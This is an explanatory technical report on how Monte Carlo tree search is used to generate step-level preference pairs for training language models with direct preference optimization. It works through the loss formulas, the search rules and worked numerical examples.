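# Monte Carlo tree search as a source of preference data for language models

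## What are preference pairs and tree search, and why combine them?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is an algorithm for choosing among sequences of decisions. It builds a tree of options through repeated trials, running more of them on branches that have done well or have hardly been tried. Programmers developed it for board games, above all Go. Since 2024, researchers have also used it to make training data for language models. The search branches a model's answer at many points, estimates how well each branch turns out, and labels one branch as better than another. A training method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then shifts the model towards the better branches, without human raters having to read the answers.

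### Writing token by token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

$$P_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again, as the survey *Thinking Machines* describes (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and Ekbal, 2025). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

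Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. The policy is a probability distribution over what to write next. The prefix is the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far.

### Preference pairs and where they come from

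A preference pair consists of two continuations of the same prompt or prefix, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The pair records which is better, but not by how much or why. The labels first came from people. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe a procedure in which the model writes two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks one. They note that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good answer.

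Human labels are still expensive, so a second language model now often judges the answers. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods are labeled this way. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, the developers sampled four answers per prompt from the model in training and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. A judging model has its own biases, and tends to favor long answers and answers that resemble its own. To limit the length bias, the developers discarded pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other.

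When a question has a correct answer, a program can label the responses. *Q-Reflector* (2026) concerns a model that judges an action in a graphical interface from images taken before and after it. The researchers sampled five responses per input and paired those that gave the right verdict with those that gave the wrong one. They obtained 559 pairs from 880 inputs, so at least 321 inputs yielded no pairs. The method inevitably loses some inputs because each pair needs a right response and a wrong one. A model that is right nine times in ten will give five right answers in a row 59 percent of the time, which leaves no wrong answer to form a pair.

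The last two recipes both sample several complete answers independently, score them, and pair high scorers with low scorers. Below, "rejection sampling" means this method. (Lambert uses the term for a similar method that trains the model only on the top answers and forms no pairs.) The pairing rule can vary. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) takes the best of all the samples as the chosen answer but the worst of only five random ones as the rejected answer, so that drawing more samples improves the chosen answer without making the rejected one worse. Rejection sampling is simple and takes little compute, so tree search is worth the extra effort only if it works better.

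### The DPO loss

The older way of using preference pairs had two stages. Developers first trained a reward model, a separate network that scores answers as the raters would, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov and colleagues collapsed the two stages into one. For a single pair, their loss (the number that training drives down) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log g(y_w) - \log g(y_l)]\bigr)$$

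The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected answer (the loser).
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy in training assigns to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training.
- $g(y)$ is the first of these probabilities divided by the second: the factor by which training has made answer $y$ more or less likely.
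- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Training averages this loss over all the pairs in the dataset.

The formula starts from a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that a rater picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Suppose also that the aim of training is a high average reward, minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. The best policy under that aim has an exact form. Taking $g(y)$ for that policy and solving for the reward gives

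$$r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log g(y) + \log Z(x)]$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which would take far too much computation to evaluate. But it depends only on the prompt, which is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves the expression inside the loss. The same cancellation works if $x$ is a prompt plus part of an answer, provided both continuations start from exactly that text.

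A small case shows how the loss moves. The prompt asks for 17 × 6, the chosen answer is 102 and the rejected answer is 112. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30. With $\beta = 1$, to keep the arithmetic easy:

| State of the policy | Probability of 102 | Probability of 112 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| 102 rises, 112 falls | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.288 |
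| 102 falls, 112 rises | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.386 |
| Both fall, 112 further | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.288 |

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or 0.693. The wrong answer is more probable than the right one, but this doesn't affect the loss, which measures only movement away from the reference model. In the second row, the chosen answer's probability has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the rejected answer's has halved. The first factor is three times the second, so the loss drops to $-\log \tfrac{3}{4}$. In the third row the movement is reversed, and the loss is twice its starting value.

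The fourth row has the same loss as the second, although the correct answer is now half as probable as it was at the start. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' changes in probability, and the rejected answer has fallen to a sixth. Lambert writes that the probabilities of both answers often fall together in practice, and describes this as one of the core issues with DPO. In the example, answers outside the pair now have 85 percent of the probability, up from 50 percent. Some researchers suspect that this shift encourages behaviour that nobody trained for, but Lambert writes that its exact impact is not well known.

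The size of each update also varies, because DPO weights a pair by how wrongly the policy currently orders it, relative to the reference model (as Rafailov and colleagues show). In the table the weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 in the second row and 0.75 in the third. Pairs the policy has already learned therefore produce smaller updates. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate. With a smaller $\beta$, the updates shrink more slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$ the second row would have a loss of 0.640, and the policy would have to move much further before the updates became negligible.

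### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree search comes from a different problem, choosing moves in board games. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in the middle of a game and a Go player about 200, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). A program can't examine every line of play in Go, and programmers had no quick and reliable formula for scoring an unfinished position. As a crude substitute, a few of them in the 1990s had programs play random moves to the end of the game many times and average the results. This worked better than chance but not well. In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined the random games with a growing search tree, and Go programs improved rapidly.

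In MCTS, a node of the tree stands for a position in the game, and a branch stands for a move. For a language model, a node stands for a prefix of the answer, and a branch stands for the next step, such as a line of reasoning. Each trial has four phases.

1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest selection score at each node, until it reaches a node with branches it has not tried.
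2. **Expansion.** It adds one of those untried branches to the tree as a new node.
3. **Simulation.** It plays on from the new node to the end by some fast method, originally random moves. This trial run is a rollout.
4. **Backup.** It carries the result back up the path to the root. Every node on the path adds one to its visit count and, after a win, one to its win count.

A typical search in a game repeats this cycle 1,000 to 10,000 times. The program then plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest win rate. Plaat explains that a high win rate may rest on a few lucky rollouts, whereas a branch collects many visits only if it keeps doing well.

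Everything turns on the selection score. The best-known rule is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006:

$$\text{UCT}(k) = \frac{w_k}{n_k} + C \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_k}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the number of wins through branch $k$, $n_k$ the number of visits to it, $N$ the number of visits to its parent node, and $C$ a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is the win rate, which draws the search to branches that look promising. The second term is larger for branches with fewer visits.

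Plaat's worked example has a root with two branches, $a$ and $b$, and $C = 1$. The first rollout through $a$ is a win and the first through $b$ is a loss. Branch $a$ now scores 1.83 and $b$ scores 0.83, so the third trial goes to $a$. Suppose every further rollout through $a$ also wins. The score of $a$ falls towards 1 as its visits accumulate, while the score of $b$ rises slowly with the logarithm of the total number of trials. After ten trials, nine of them wins through $a$, branch $b$ scores 1.52 and $a$ scores 1.51, so the eleventh trial goes to $b$ despite its early loss.

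The casino problem behind the formula shows most clearly why such patience is needed. One slot machine pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1, and another pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. After 50 plays on each, the first has almost certainly paid out and the second probably has not, yet the second pays twice as much per play on average. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with enough trials their rule converges on the true value of a position under best play by both sides, but there is no such assurance with few trials.

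### Training a network on its own search

A search finds a good move for one position, but the result isn't kept for later searches, so the next idea was to train a neural network on it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing itself. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The probabilities guide the selection phase, and the estimate replaces the rollouts. After 1,600 trials, each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, and these new probabilities are usually much better than the network's original ones. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimate closer to the actual result of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger,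 and the process repeats.

For this reason the paper describes MCTS as a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes in a policy and returns a better one. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75 percent of games, the finished network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search and 5,185 with search. Training had moved a great deal of skill into the network, which without search played almost as well as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, a search program that had beaten the European champion. But much of the program's strength still came from search. Later in 2017 Silver, Hubert and colleagues generalised the program as AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and it beat the leading chess program Stockfish without losing any of 100 games.

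Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, arrived at the same loop, which they described in general terms and called Expert Iteration. A slow "expert", the tree search, finds good moves in a sample of positions, and a fast "apprentice", the network, learns to imitate them. The apprentice then guides the expert's next search. In the board game Hex, a search guided by a trained apprentice won 97 percent of games against the same search without one. The guidance halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of trials in the plain search raised its win rate to only 56 percent. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) groups Expert Iteration with AlphaZero because both use search to improve a policy several moves deep rather than just one.

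One of the Hex experiments is relevant to preference data because it suggests that a network benefits from learning how the search ranked the moves it didn't choose. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict only the move that the search finally chose, and another to match the share of visits each move received. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 percent, but the second network played about 50 Elo points better.

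### From one score to many comparisons

The method in this report combines the two lines of work. Suppose a model writes a twenty-line solution to a mathematics problem and goes wrong at line twelve. Rejection sampling labels the entire solution rejected, including the eleven good lines. A tree search can keep those eleven lines as a shared prefix and try two different versions of line twelve. If eight of ten rollouts through one version reach the correct answer and only three of ten through the other do, the first version is the better step, even though the search checked only final answers against the answer key. The two versions form a sibling pair, which is a preference pair whose members branch from the same node. Repeating this at other nodes produces many comparisons between steps using only scores for finished answers. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) modeled their method on AlphaZero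 in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*. They draw one pair from each level of the tree and train on the pairs with DPO.

Searching over text differs from searching over board games in two ways. The rules of Go determine the legal moves, but the number of possible next lines in a proof is practically unlimited, so the policy has to propose a few candidates at each node. The rules of Go also determine who has won, whereas the score for text has to come from another source, such as an answer key, a judging model or the policy's own assessment. Besides providing data for training the model, tree search can be used while answering a question, without changing the model's weights.

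### Scoring the outcome and scoring the process

An outcome reward scores a finished answer, typically by whether the final result is correct, while a process reward scores the individual steps. Lambert describes the usual process reward model as a network that marks each step correct, neutral or incorrect, and stresses that the mark reflects whether the step is sound, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever an answer key exists, but they can reward bad reasoning. *Q-Reflector*, which selected its pairs by final verdict alone, warns that "correct verdicts do not guarantee correct explanations". Process labels can catch such cases, but a person or a model has to write them.

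Researchers disagree about whether process or outcome supervision trains better reasoners. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues report that early work found an advantage for process supervision, and that DPO on whole answers did poorly at reasoning because it lacked step-level detail. They also note that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, performed better with outcome rewards alone.

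Tree search falls between process rewards and outcome rewards. It gives each step a Q value, which estimates how well the answer will turn out if the model takes that step from that prefix. Like a process reward, the Q value applies to a single step, but in the simplest version it is computed entirely from outcomes. An unjustified guess that happens to lead to the right answer therefore gets a high Q value, while a sound first step in a proof that the model is too weak to finish gets a low one. Xie and colleagues try to correct for this by adding to the score the model's own estimate of the probability that the reasoning so far is correct.

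## How does a search tree become a set of preference pairs?

The usual method comes from Xie and colleagues, who published it in May 2024. Later researchers have mostly changed single parts of it. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps its selection and backup formulas while training models to describe images without mentioning absent objects. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists safety, medicine and chemistry among the other fields where researchers now train models on tree-search data.

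### Growing the tree

For mathematics problems, Xie and colleagues had the policy propose five candidates for the opening step and three for each later one, with at most 64 tokens per step and four levels of steps. Such a tree has up to 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 paths, of which the search follows only a few. It chooses among the candidates with a rule called PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Christopher Rosin published in 2011. At each node it takes the step with the highest value of

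$$\text{PUCT}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\; p(a \mid s)\; \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $s$ is the prefix at the node, $a$ a candidate step, and $s'$ the prefix with that step added.
- $Q(s,a)$ is the step's current Q value.
- $N(s)$ and $N(s')$ are the visit counts of the two prefixes.
- $p(a \mid s)$ is the prior, the policy's own probability for the step, adjusted for length.
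- $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The prior is the main difference from the UCT rule. Steps to which the policy assigns a higher probability get a larger bonus, so the search tries them more often early on. The bonus also shrinks faster as visits accumulate, roughly in proportion to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The length adjustment divides the policy's probability by the number of tokens in the step, raised to a power $\lambda$. Xie and colleagues added it to discourage overlong reasoning. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.25, so doubling a step's length divides its prior by a further 2.4. Even without the penalty, each additional token lowers a step's probability. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, and sixty give 0.002. With the formula as written, a long step gets almost no exploration bonus, so whether the search returns to it depends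 on its Q value alone.

The Q values come from a score for each prefix, $R(s) = O(s) + C(s)$. The outcome term $O$ is 1 for a finished answer that is correct, −1 for a finished answer that is wrong, and 0 for an unfinished one. The self-evaluation term $C$ is the probability that the policy assigns to "correct" when a prompt asks whether the solution is heading the right way. The reward for a step is the change it makes to the score:

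$$r(s,a) = R(s') - R(s)$$

If an unfinished step raises the self-evaluation from 0.6 to 0.7, its reward is 0.1. If the next step finishes the answer correctly and raises the self-evaluation to 0.9, the score goes from 0.7 to 1.9, so that step's reward is 1.2.

Each trial continues from the new node, selecting and expanding, until the answer ends or reaches the maximum length. The search then works back from the end to the root and updates three numbers along the path:

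$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

$$V(s) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a N(s')\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s')}$$

$$N(s) \leftarrow N(s) + 1$$

The value of a prefix, $V(s)$, is the average of the Q values of the steps that follow it, weighted by visit count. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards.

Each reward is a change in score, so if $\gamma$ is 1, the scores of the intermediate prefixes cancel along any finished path. $Q(s,a)$ is then the average final score of the answers reached through $a$, minus $R(s)$. Siblings share the same $R(s)$, so their Q values differ by the difference between their average final scores. The model's evaluation of an unfinished step therefore affects the Q value only until the search has finished answers through that step. If $\gamma$ is below 1, some of that evaluation stays in the Q value.

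### Taking a pair from the tree

Xie and colleagues run five trials for each step of the answer and then use the Q values as labels. When a level of the tree has several parent nodes, they use only the one with the largest product of its visit count and the range of its children's visit counts. A node with ten visits whose children have five, three and two scores 10 × 3 = 30. A node with twelve visits spread evenly over three children scores 12 × 0 = 0. Under the selected parent, the child with the highest Q value becomes the chosen step and the child with the lowest the rejected step. A tree with four levels therefore gives at most four pairs.

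An invented example shows the arithmetic. A node has ten visits, $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1, and the policy has proposed three next steps.

| Step | Prior | Visits | Q value | PUCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.19 |

The score for A is $0.6 + 0.5 \times \sqrt{10}/6$, or 0.86. If the search stops here, A is the chosen step, C is the rejected one, and B is left out of the training data.

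Five visits and two visits are thin evidence, so Xie and colleagues don't treat the label as certain. They use a version of DPO that Eric Mitchell proposed for noisy labels. Writing $h$ for $\log g(y_w) - \log g(y_l)$, the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss, the loss for a pair becomes

$$\ell = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{N_w/N_l + 1}$$

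Here $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visit counts of the chosen and rejected steps. The smoothing term $\alpha$ is the rejected step's share of their combined visits. For A against C it is $1/(5/2+1)$, or about 0.29, so the loss treats the label as right with probability 0.71.

At the start of training, this pair pulls on the policy with $1 - 2\alpha$, or 43 percent, of the force of a certain label. The smoothed loss also has a lowest point, whereas the ordinary one keeps falling as the policy separates the two steps. Setting the derivative to zero puts that point where

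$$\frac{g(y_w)}{g(y_l)} = \left(\frac{N_w}{N_l}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the policy should raise A's probability relative to C's by a factor of 2.5, the ratio of their visits. This resembles AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned to match the search's visit shares. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Xie and colleagues used, the factor is about 9,500. So in practice, the smoothing weakens the effect of doubtful pairs but seldom eliminates it.

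The search runs one more trial through A, which has the highest PUCT score. Suppose the trial fails and returns −1. For simplicity, we treat the Q value as the running average of all results through the step, the rule that *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) used for a model that navigates websites. The Q value of A then falls to $(5 \times 0.6 - 1)/6$, or 0.33. Suppose the next trial through A also fails.

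| State of the search | Visits to A, B, C | Q value of A | PUCT of A | PUCT of B | Pair | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visits | 5, 3, 2 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.44 | A over C | 0.29 |
| After one failure | 6, 3, 2 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.45 | A over C | 0.25 |
| After two failures | 7, 3, 2 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.46 | B over C | 0.40 |

The first failure leaves the pair unchanged but lowers $\alpha$, because a visit counts the same whether it ends in success or failure. Training would then give the label more weight, even though the evidence for A is weaker. A longer search corrects this, because after the second failure B has the highest Q value, replaces A in the pair, and gets the next trial. A short search may end before this happens. With five trials spread over five opening candidates, each candidate gets one visit on average.

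The formula can reverse a label. If the step with the highest Q value has one visit and the step with the lowest has three, $\alpha$ is 0.75, and the loss pulls the policy towards the rejected step. This may be sensible when the high Q value comes from a single lucky rollout, but it means that which step a pair trains the model to prefer depends on visit counts as well as Q values.

### Candidates that differ only in wording

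Visit counts have a further weakness in text because a line of reasoning, unlike a move in Go, can be phrased in countless ways, and the tree gives each phrasing its own node. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real search on an algebra problem. The search had explored one branch eight times and two others once each. One of the two repeated the well-explored derivation in different words, while the other took a new approach through symmetric sums. UCT treated both as equally unexplored.

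Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if every inferior strategy comes in $m$ equivalent versions, a search with separate counts for each version loses $m$ times as much reward in the long run as one that shares counts among them. They replace the visit count in the selection rule with an estimate of how familiar a branch is, computed from the policy's internal representations. With the trained policy held fixed, this change to the answer-time search raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 points for one model and 2.71 for another.

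They train with reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs, but smoothing by visit counts has the same flaw. Suppose a good strategy gets six visits, split evenly among three wordings, and a bad strategy with one wording gets two. Pairing any of the good wordings with the bad one gives $\alpha = 0.5$, which does not push the policy in either direction. Counting the three good wordings together would lower $\alpha$ to 0.25.

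Most researchers deal with this by removing near-copies before the search spends trials on them. Xie and colleagues merged identical steps. Chen and colleagues discarded candidates whose embeddings, numerical summaries of meaning, were too similar. In *Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) merged steps for Chinese legal exam questions when their BLEU-4 score, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, was above 0.7. Filtering on surface similarity is risky in mathematics because "17 × 6 = 102" and "17 × 6 = 112" are nearly the same text, but a preference pair should teach the model to prefer the correct one.

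Liu and colleagues also found that their model's opening guesses at an answer were usually the same option. They replaced these guesses with randomly drawn options so that the branches differed from the first level onward. Without the random guesses, the average accuracy of the trained model fell from 64.80 to 62.96 percent.

### How long should a step be?

Shorter steps locate a mistake more precisely but make the tree deeper. If Xie and colleagues had halved their steps to 32 tokens and searched to the same total length, the tree would have had eight levels and up to 10,935 paths instead of 135. Many of these shorter steps also don't affect the outcome, so the search wastes trials on them. Pivotal token search goes furthest in shortening the step, looking for single tokens that sharply change the chance of success.

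Ending each step after a fixed number of tokens works for any text, but it can cut a sentence or a calculation in half. When steps end at natural boundaries, a program or a model can check each step directly. Chen and colleagues end each step at the close of a sentence and ask the model whether that sentence mentions anything absent from the image. *LearNAT* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains models to turn questions into database queries. Each step is a subtask with its own fragment of query code, and a program compares the fragment's structure with the known correct query. In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a step can include code and the result of running it.

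For models that act, the action is a natural unit. Putta and colleagues treat a thought, a browser command and an explanation together as one step; their restaurant bookings took 13.9 steps on average. *MCTS-EP* (2025) similarly collects step-level pairs for the planning of embodied agents. Structured steps require the policy to write in the expected format. Liu and colleagues mark each step with tags, and the search discards any step it can't parse, so they had to train their general-purpose models on the tags before the first search.

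Plans are the coarsest steps in use. In *CPL* (2024), the search branches on the steps of an abstract plan, and only the last step writes out the solution. This is meant to teach the model skills that carry over to other tasks. But a sound plan can get a low score because of an arithmetic error in the solution. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) covers both coarse and fine scales, with separate supervision for a short description of each step and for its detailed content.

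The number of candidates matters as well as their length. For multiple-choice science and common-sense questions, Xie and colleagues compared searches with three candidates at every level against searches with four at the first level and two at each later level. The second arrangement allows 16 paths instead of 27, yet the model trained on its data scored up to 1.7 points higher on five of seven test sets. Widening the tree also added little data, because they kept only pairs along the paths that reached a correct answer.

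### Which pairs to keep

Even a small tree contains many possible pairs. The main recipes select from them differently:

| Work | Members of a pair | Minimum Q gap | Limit on pairs | Chosen step must lead to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Siblings | None | One per level | Yes |
| Putta and colleagues | Siblings, in every combination | Yes | None | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Siblings and more distant branches | 0.1 | 20 per question | Yes |
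| Chen and colleagues | Siblings and whole answers | 0.05, for siblings | One per level, plus one pair of whole answers | No |

A preference pair can compare single steps or whole continuations. Pairing single steps limits training to the text where two branches diverge. Pairing whole continuations also trains the model on what each step led to, but it includes text that may be unrelated to the difference in score. Chen and colleagues use both kinds. They pair the complete paths with the highest and lowest total Q values, then pair each step of the best path with its worst sibling. *FastMCTS* (2025) compares single steps where the search has tested them repeatedly, and whole branches where it has tried each only once.

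Liu and colleagues trained models on both kinds, and those trained on step-level pairs did better on most of their exam sets, by as much as 9.32 points on one. In their full recipe, half of the pairs are siblings, a quarter match branches at the same depth under different parents, and the rest match branches at different depths. They included the same-depth pairs so that the model could not learn to recognise the chosen branch by its depth. Leaving out the sibling pairs reduced average accuracy from 64.80 to 62.62 percent, and leaving out the same-depth pairs reduced it to 63.23.

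Liu and colleagues require a gap of at least 0.1 between the Q values of two paired steps, because steps with closer values, such as 0.31 and 0.29, may differ only because the search stopped early. The threshold removes near-ties, but it can't remove much of the noise. If a Q value is a plain average of ten results scored 1 or −1, reversing one result moves it by 0.2, twice the required gap. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by averaging the predictions of a trained value network instead of relying on rollouts. A higher threshold would give cleaner labels but fewer pairs, and would drop the subtle comparisons first.

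In its second training phase, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) prioritizes pairs of responses that use the same strategy and whose scores differ by less than 0.15, so that the model learns small improvements in how to carry out that strategy. This makes sense only if the scores are precise enough for a small gap to reflect a real difference, which a handful of rollouts can't guarantee.

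Liao and colleagues put the size of the gap into the loss. They subtract the difference in reward, $\Delta$, inside the DPO formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta h - \Delta)$$

A pair with a gap of 0.6 then has to move further apart than a pair with a gap of 0.1 to reach the same loss. When they replaced this loss with ordinary DPO, the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 58.1 to 56.6 percent on one database benchmark and from 86.4 to 85.1 percent on another. They compute rewards by comparison with the correct query, so the gaps are less noisy than gaps between averaged rollouts would be.

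Some methods limit the number of pairs taken from each tree. Putta and colleagues instead pair any two explored siblings whose Q values differ by more than a threshold, so a node with four children can give six pairs. This uses all the comparisons the search provides, but the pairs overlap heavily, and questions with large, varied trees dominate the dataset. Liu and colleagues set a limit of 20 pairs per question to prevent this. They still collected about 35,000 pairs from 2,000 training questions in the later rounds, an average of 17 per question. *FastMCTS* allows five pairs per tree, and *MASPRM* (2025) allows eight after removing duplicate actions.

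Xie et al. and Liu et al. take chosen steps only from paths that end in a correct answer. Otherwise, a pair may teach the model to prefer one step to another when neither is known to lead to a correct answer. A path that reached the answer by luck still qualifies. The rule also excludes every question the search never solves, and the model has the most to learn from these questions. To include them for the harder mathematics problems, Xie et al. added reference solution steps to the training data.

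Putta and colleagues have no such rule. They compute the final Q value by combining the search average with a language model's ranking of the candidate actions. Their method can therefore draw pairs from unsolved tasks, but if all rollouts from a node fail, the search averages are all zero and only the ranking determines the labels.

### Repeating the search with the new model

Once the policy has trained on a batch of pairs, it replaces the old one in the next search. The new policy proposes the steps, supplies the priors and, in the method of Xie and colleagues, also gives the self-evaluations. One round consists of four operations:

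1. Draw a batch of prompts and search each one with the current policy.
2. Take preference pairs from the trees.
3. Train the policy on the pairs.
4. Start the next round with the trained policy.

The alternative is to build all the trees with the original model and train on that fixed dataset. Xie and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose the current policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.4, and the dataset doesn't contain that answer. The DPO loss can fall to zero without lowering that probability, in which case the probability of the correct answer can't rise above 0.6. Sampling from the current policy avoids the problem, because an answer that the policy often gives will eventually appear in a pair.

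They also prove that this on-policy version converges. If the labels are right and training reduces the loss to zero in each round, the rejected answer's probability falls to zero and the model never produces it again. With $n$ possible wrong answers, only the correct answer remains after slightly more than $n$ rounds. The proof shows why fresh data helps, but it gives little indication of how fast a real model improves, because a mathematics problem has an enormous number of possible wrong answers and the loss that Xie and colleagues use can't reach zero. For the pair A over C in the example above, the loss starts at 0.693, and smoothing keeps it from falling below 0.598.

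Too little training in each round can make the policy cycle between answers. For example, with three answers ranked from best to worst, one round might pair the first with the second and lower the second's probability, but not enough to stop the policy from sampling it. The next round might then pair the second with the third and raise the second's probability again. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend several passes of optimisation per round.

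The reference model in the DPO loss also usually changes from round to round. Liu et al. and Chen et al. both use the policy from the previous round. The loss then limits how far the policy moves within a round, but not how far it drifts from the original model over many rounds. Putta et al. store the probability of each action when the search generates it and use it in the loss, so they don't need to keep a separate reference model in memory. *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* (2024) instead keeps its pairs in a buffer and changes their weights as training proceeds.

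Some rounds can contribute more than others. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, each with 120,000 new pairs. The share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.0 percent to 32.0 in the first round, then to 28.6 and 27.6. On another benchmark, the share of real objects that the descriptions mentioned fell from 49.6 to 45.7 percent, so some of the improvement may come from describing less. Liu and colleagues ran four rounds, and the largest gain came in a later round than the first. Their untrained policy rarely found a fully correct solution, so the first search produced little good material for pairs.

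Liu and colleagues noticed that the policy's reasoning steps got shorter over successive rounds. After looking up the relevant law, the policy would often give the answer immediately, with no analysis. A correct answer earns the same reward with or without reasoning before it, so the Q values didn't discourage this. They had to remove such answers from the trees before sampling pairs.

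## What does a model learn from two answers that begin the same way?

The two members of a sibling pair share all the text before the branch. DPO exerts no direct pull on that text, so the training signal falls entirely on what comes after it. To see why, let $u$ be the part of the answer that both members share, and $a_w$ and $a_l$ the chosen and rejected continuations. A language model multiplies token probabilities, so $g$, the factor by which training has changed a text's probability, is also a product: $g(u\,a_w) = g(u)\,g(a_w \mid u)$. The quantity inside the DPO loss becomes

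$$[\log g(u) + \log g(a_w \mid u)] - [\log g(u) + \log g(a_l \mid u)] = \log g(a_w \mid u) - \log g(a_l \mid u)$$

The shared text's terms also cancel in the gradient, which sets the direction of each update, because the chosen answer pushes the probability of that text up as much as the rejected answer pushes it down. Storing the pair as two whole answers therefore has the same effect as storing it as two continuations of a longer prompt. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes masking the shared tokens when training on tree data, but with the plain DPO loss the mask removes only terms that cancel anyway. The mask would matter for a loss that divides each answer's log probability by its length, because the shared text would then have different weights in answers of different lengths.

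*Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) treats the cancellation as a defect of pairing whole paths from a tree, which often share a long opening. If two twenty-line solutions first differ at line twelve, pairing them trains the model directly only on line twelve and the lines after it. The first eleven lines change only indirectly, because the same weights produce every line. The paper instead takes a pair at every step, so that each line of the opening gets its own comparison at the node where it began.

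### Pairs that share nothing

Two independently sampled answers usually diverge within a few words, so few of their terms cancel in the DPO loss. DPO then pushes up every later token of the chosen answer and pushes down every later token of the rejected one, including those in correct lines. The pushes also differ in size for reasons unrelated to quality. A model computes each token's probability from raw scores called logits. The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, and a token with a probability of 0.12 gets 0.88.

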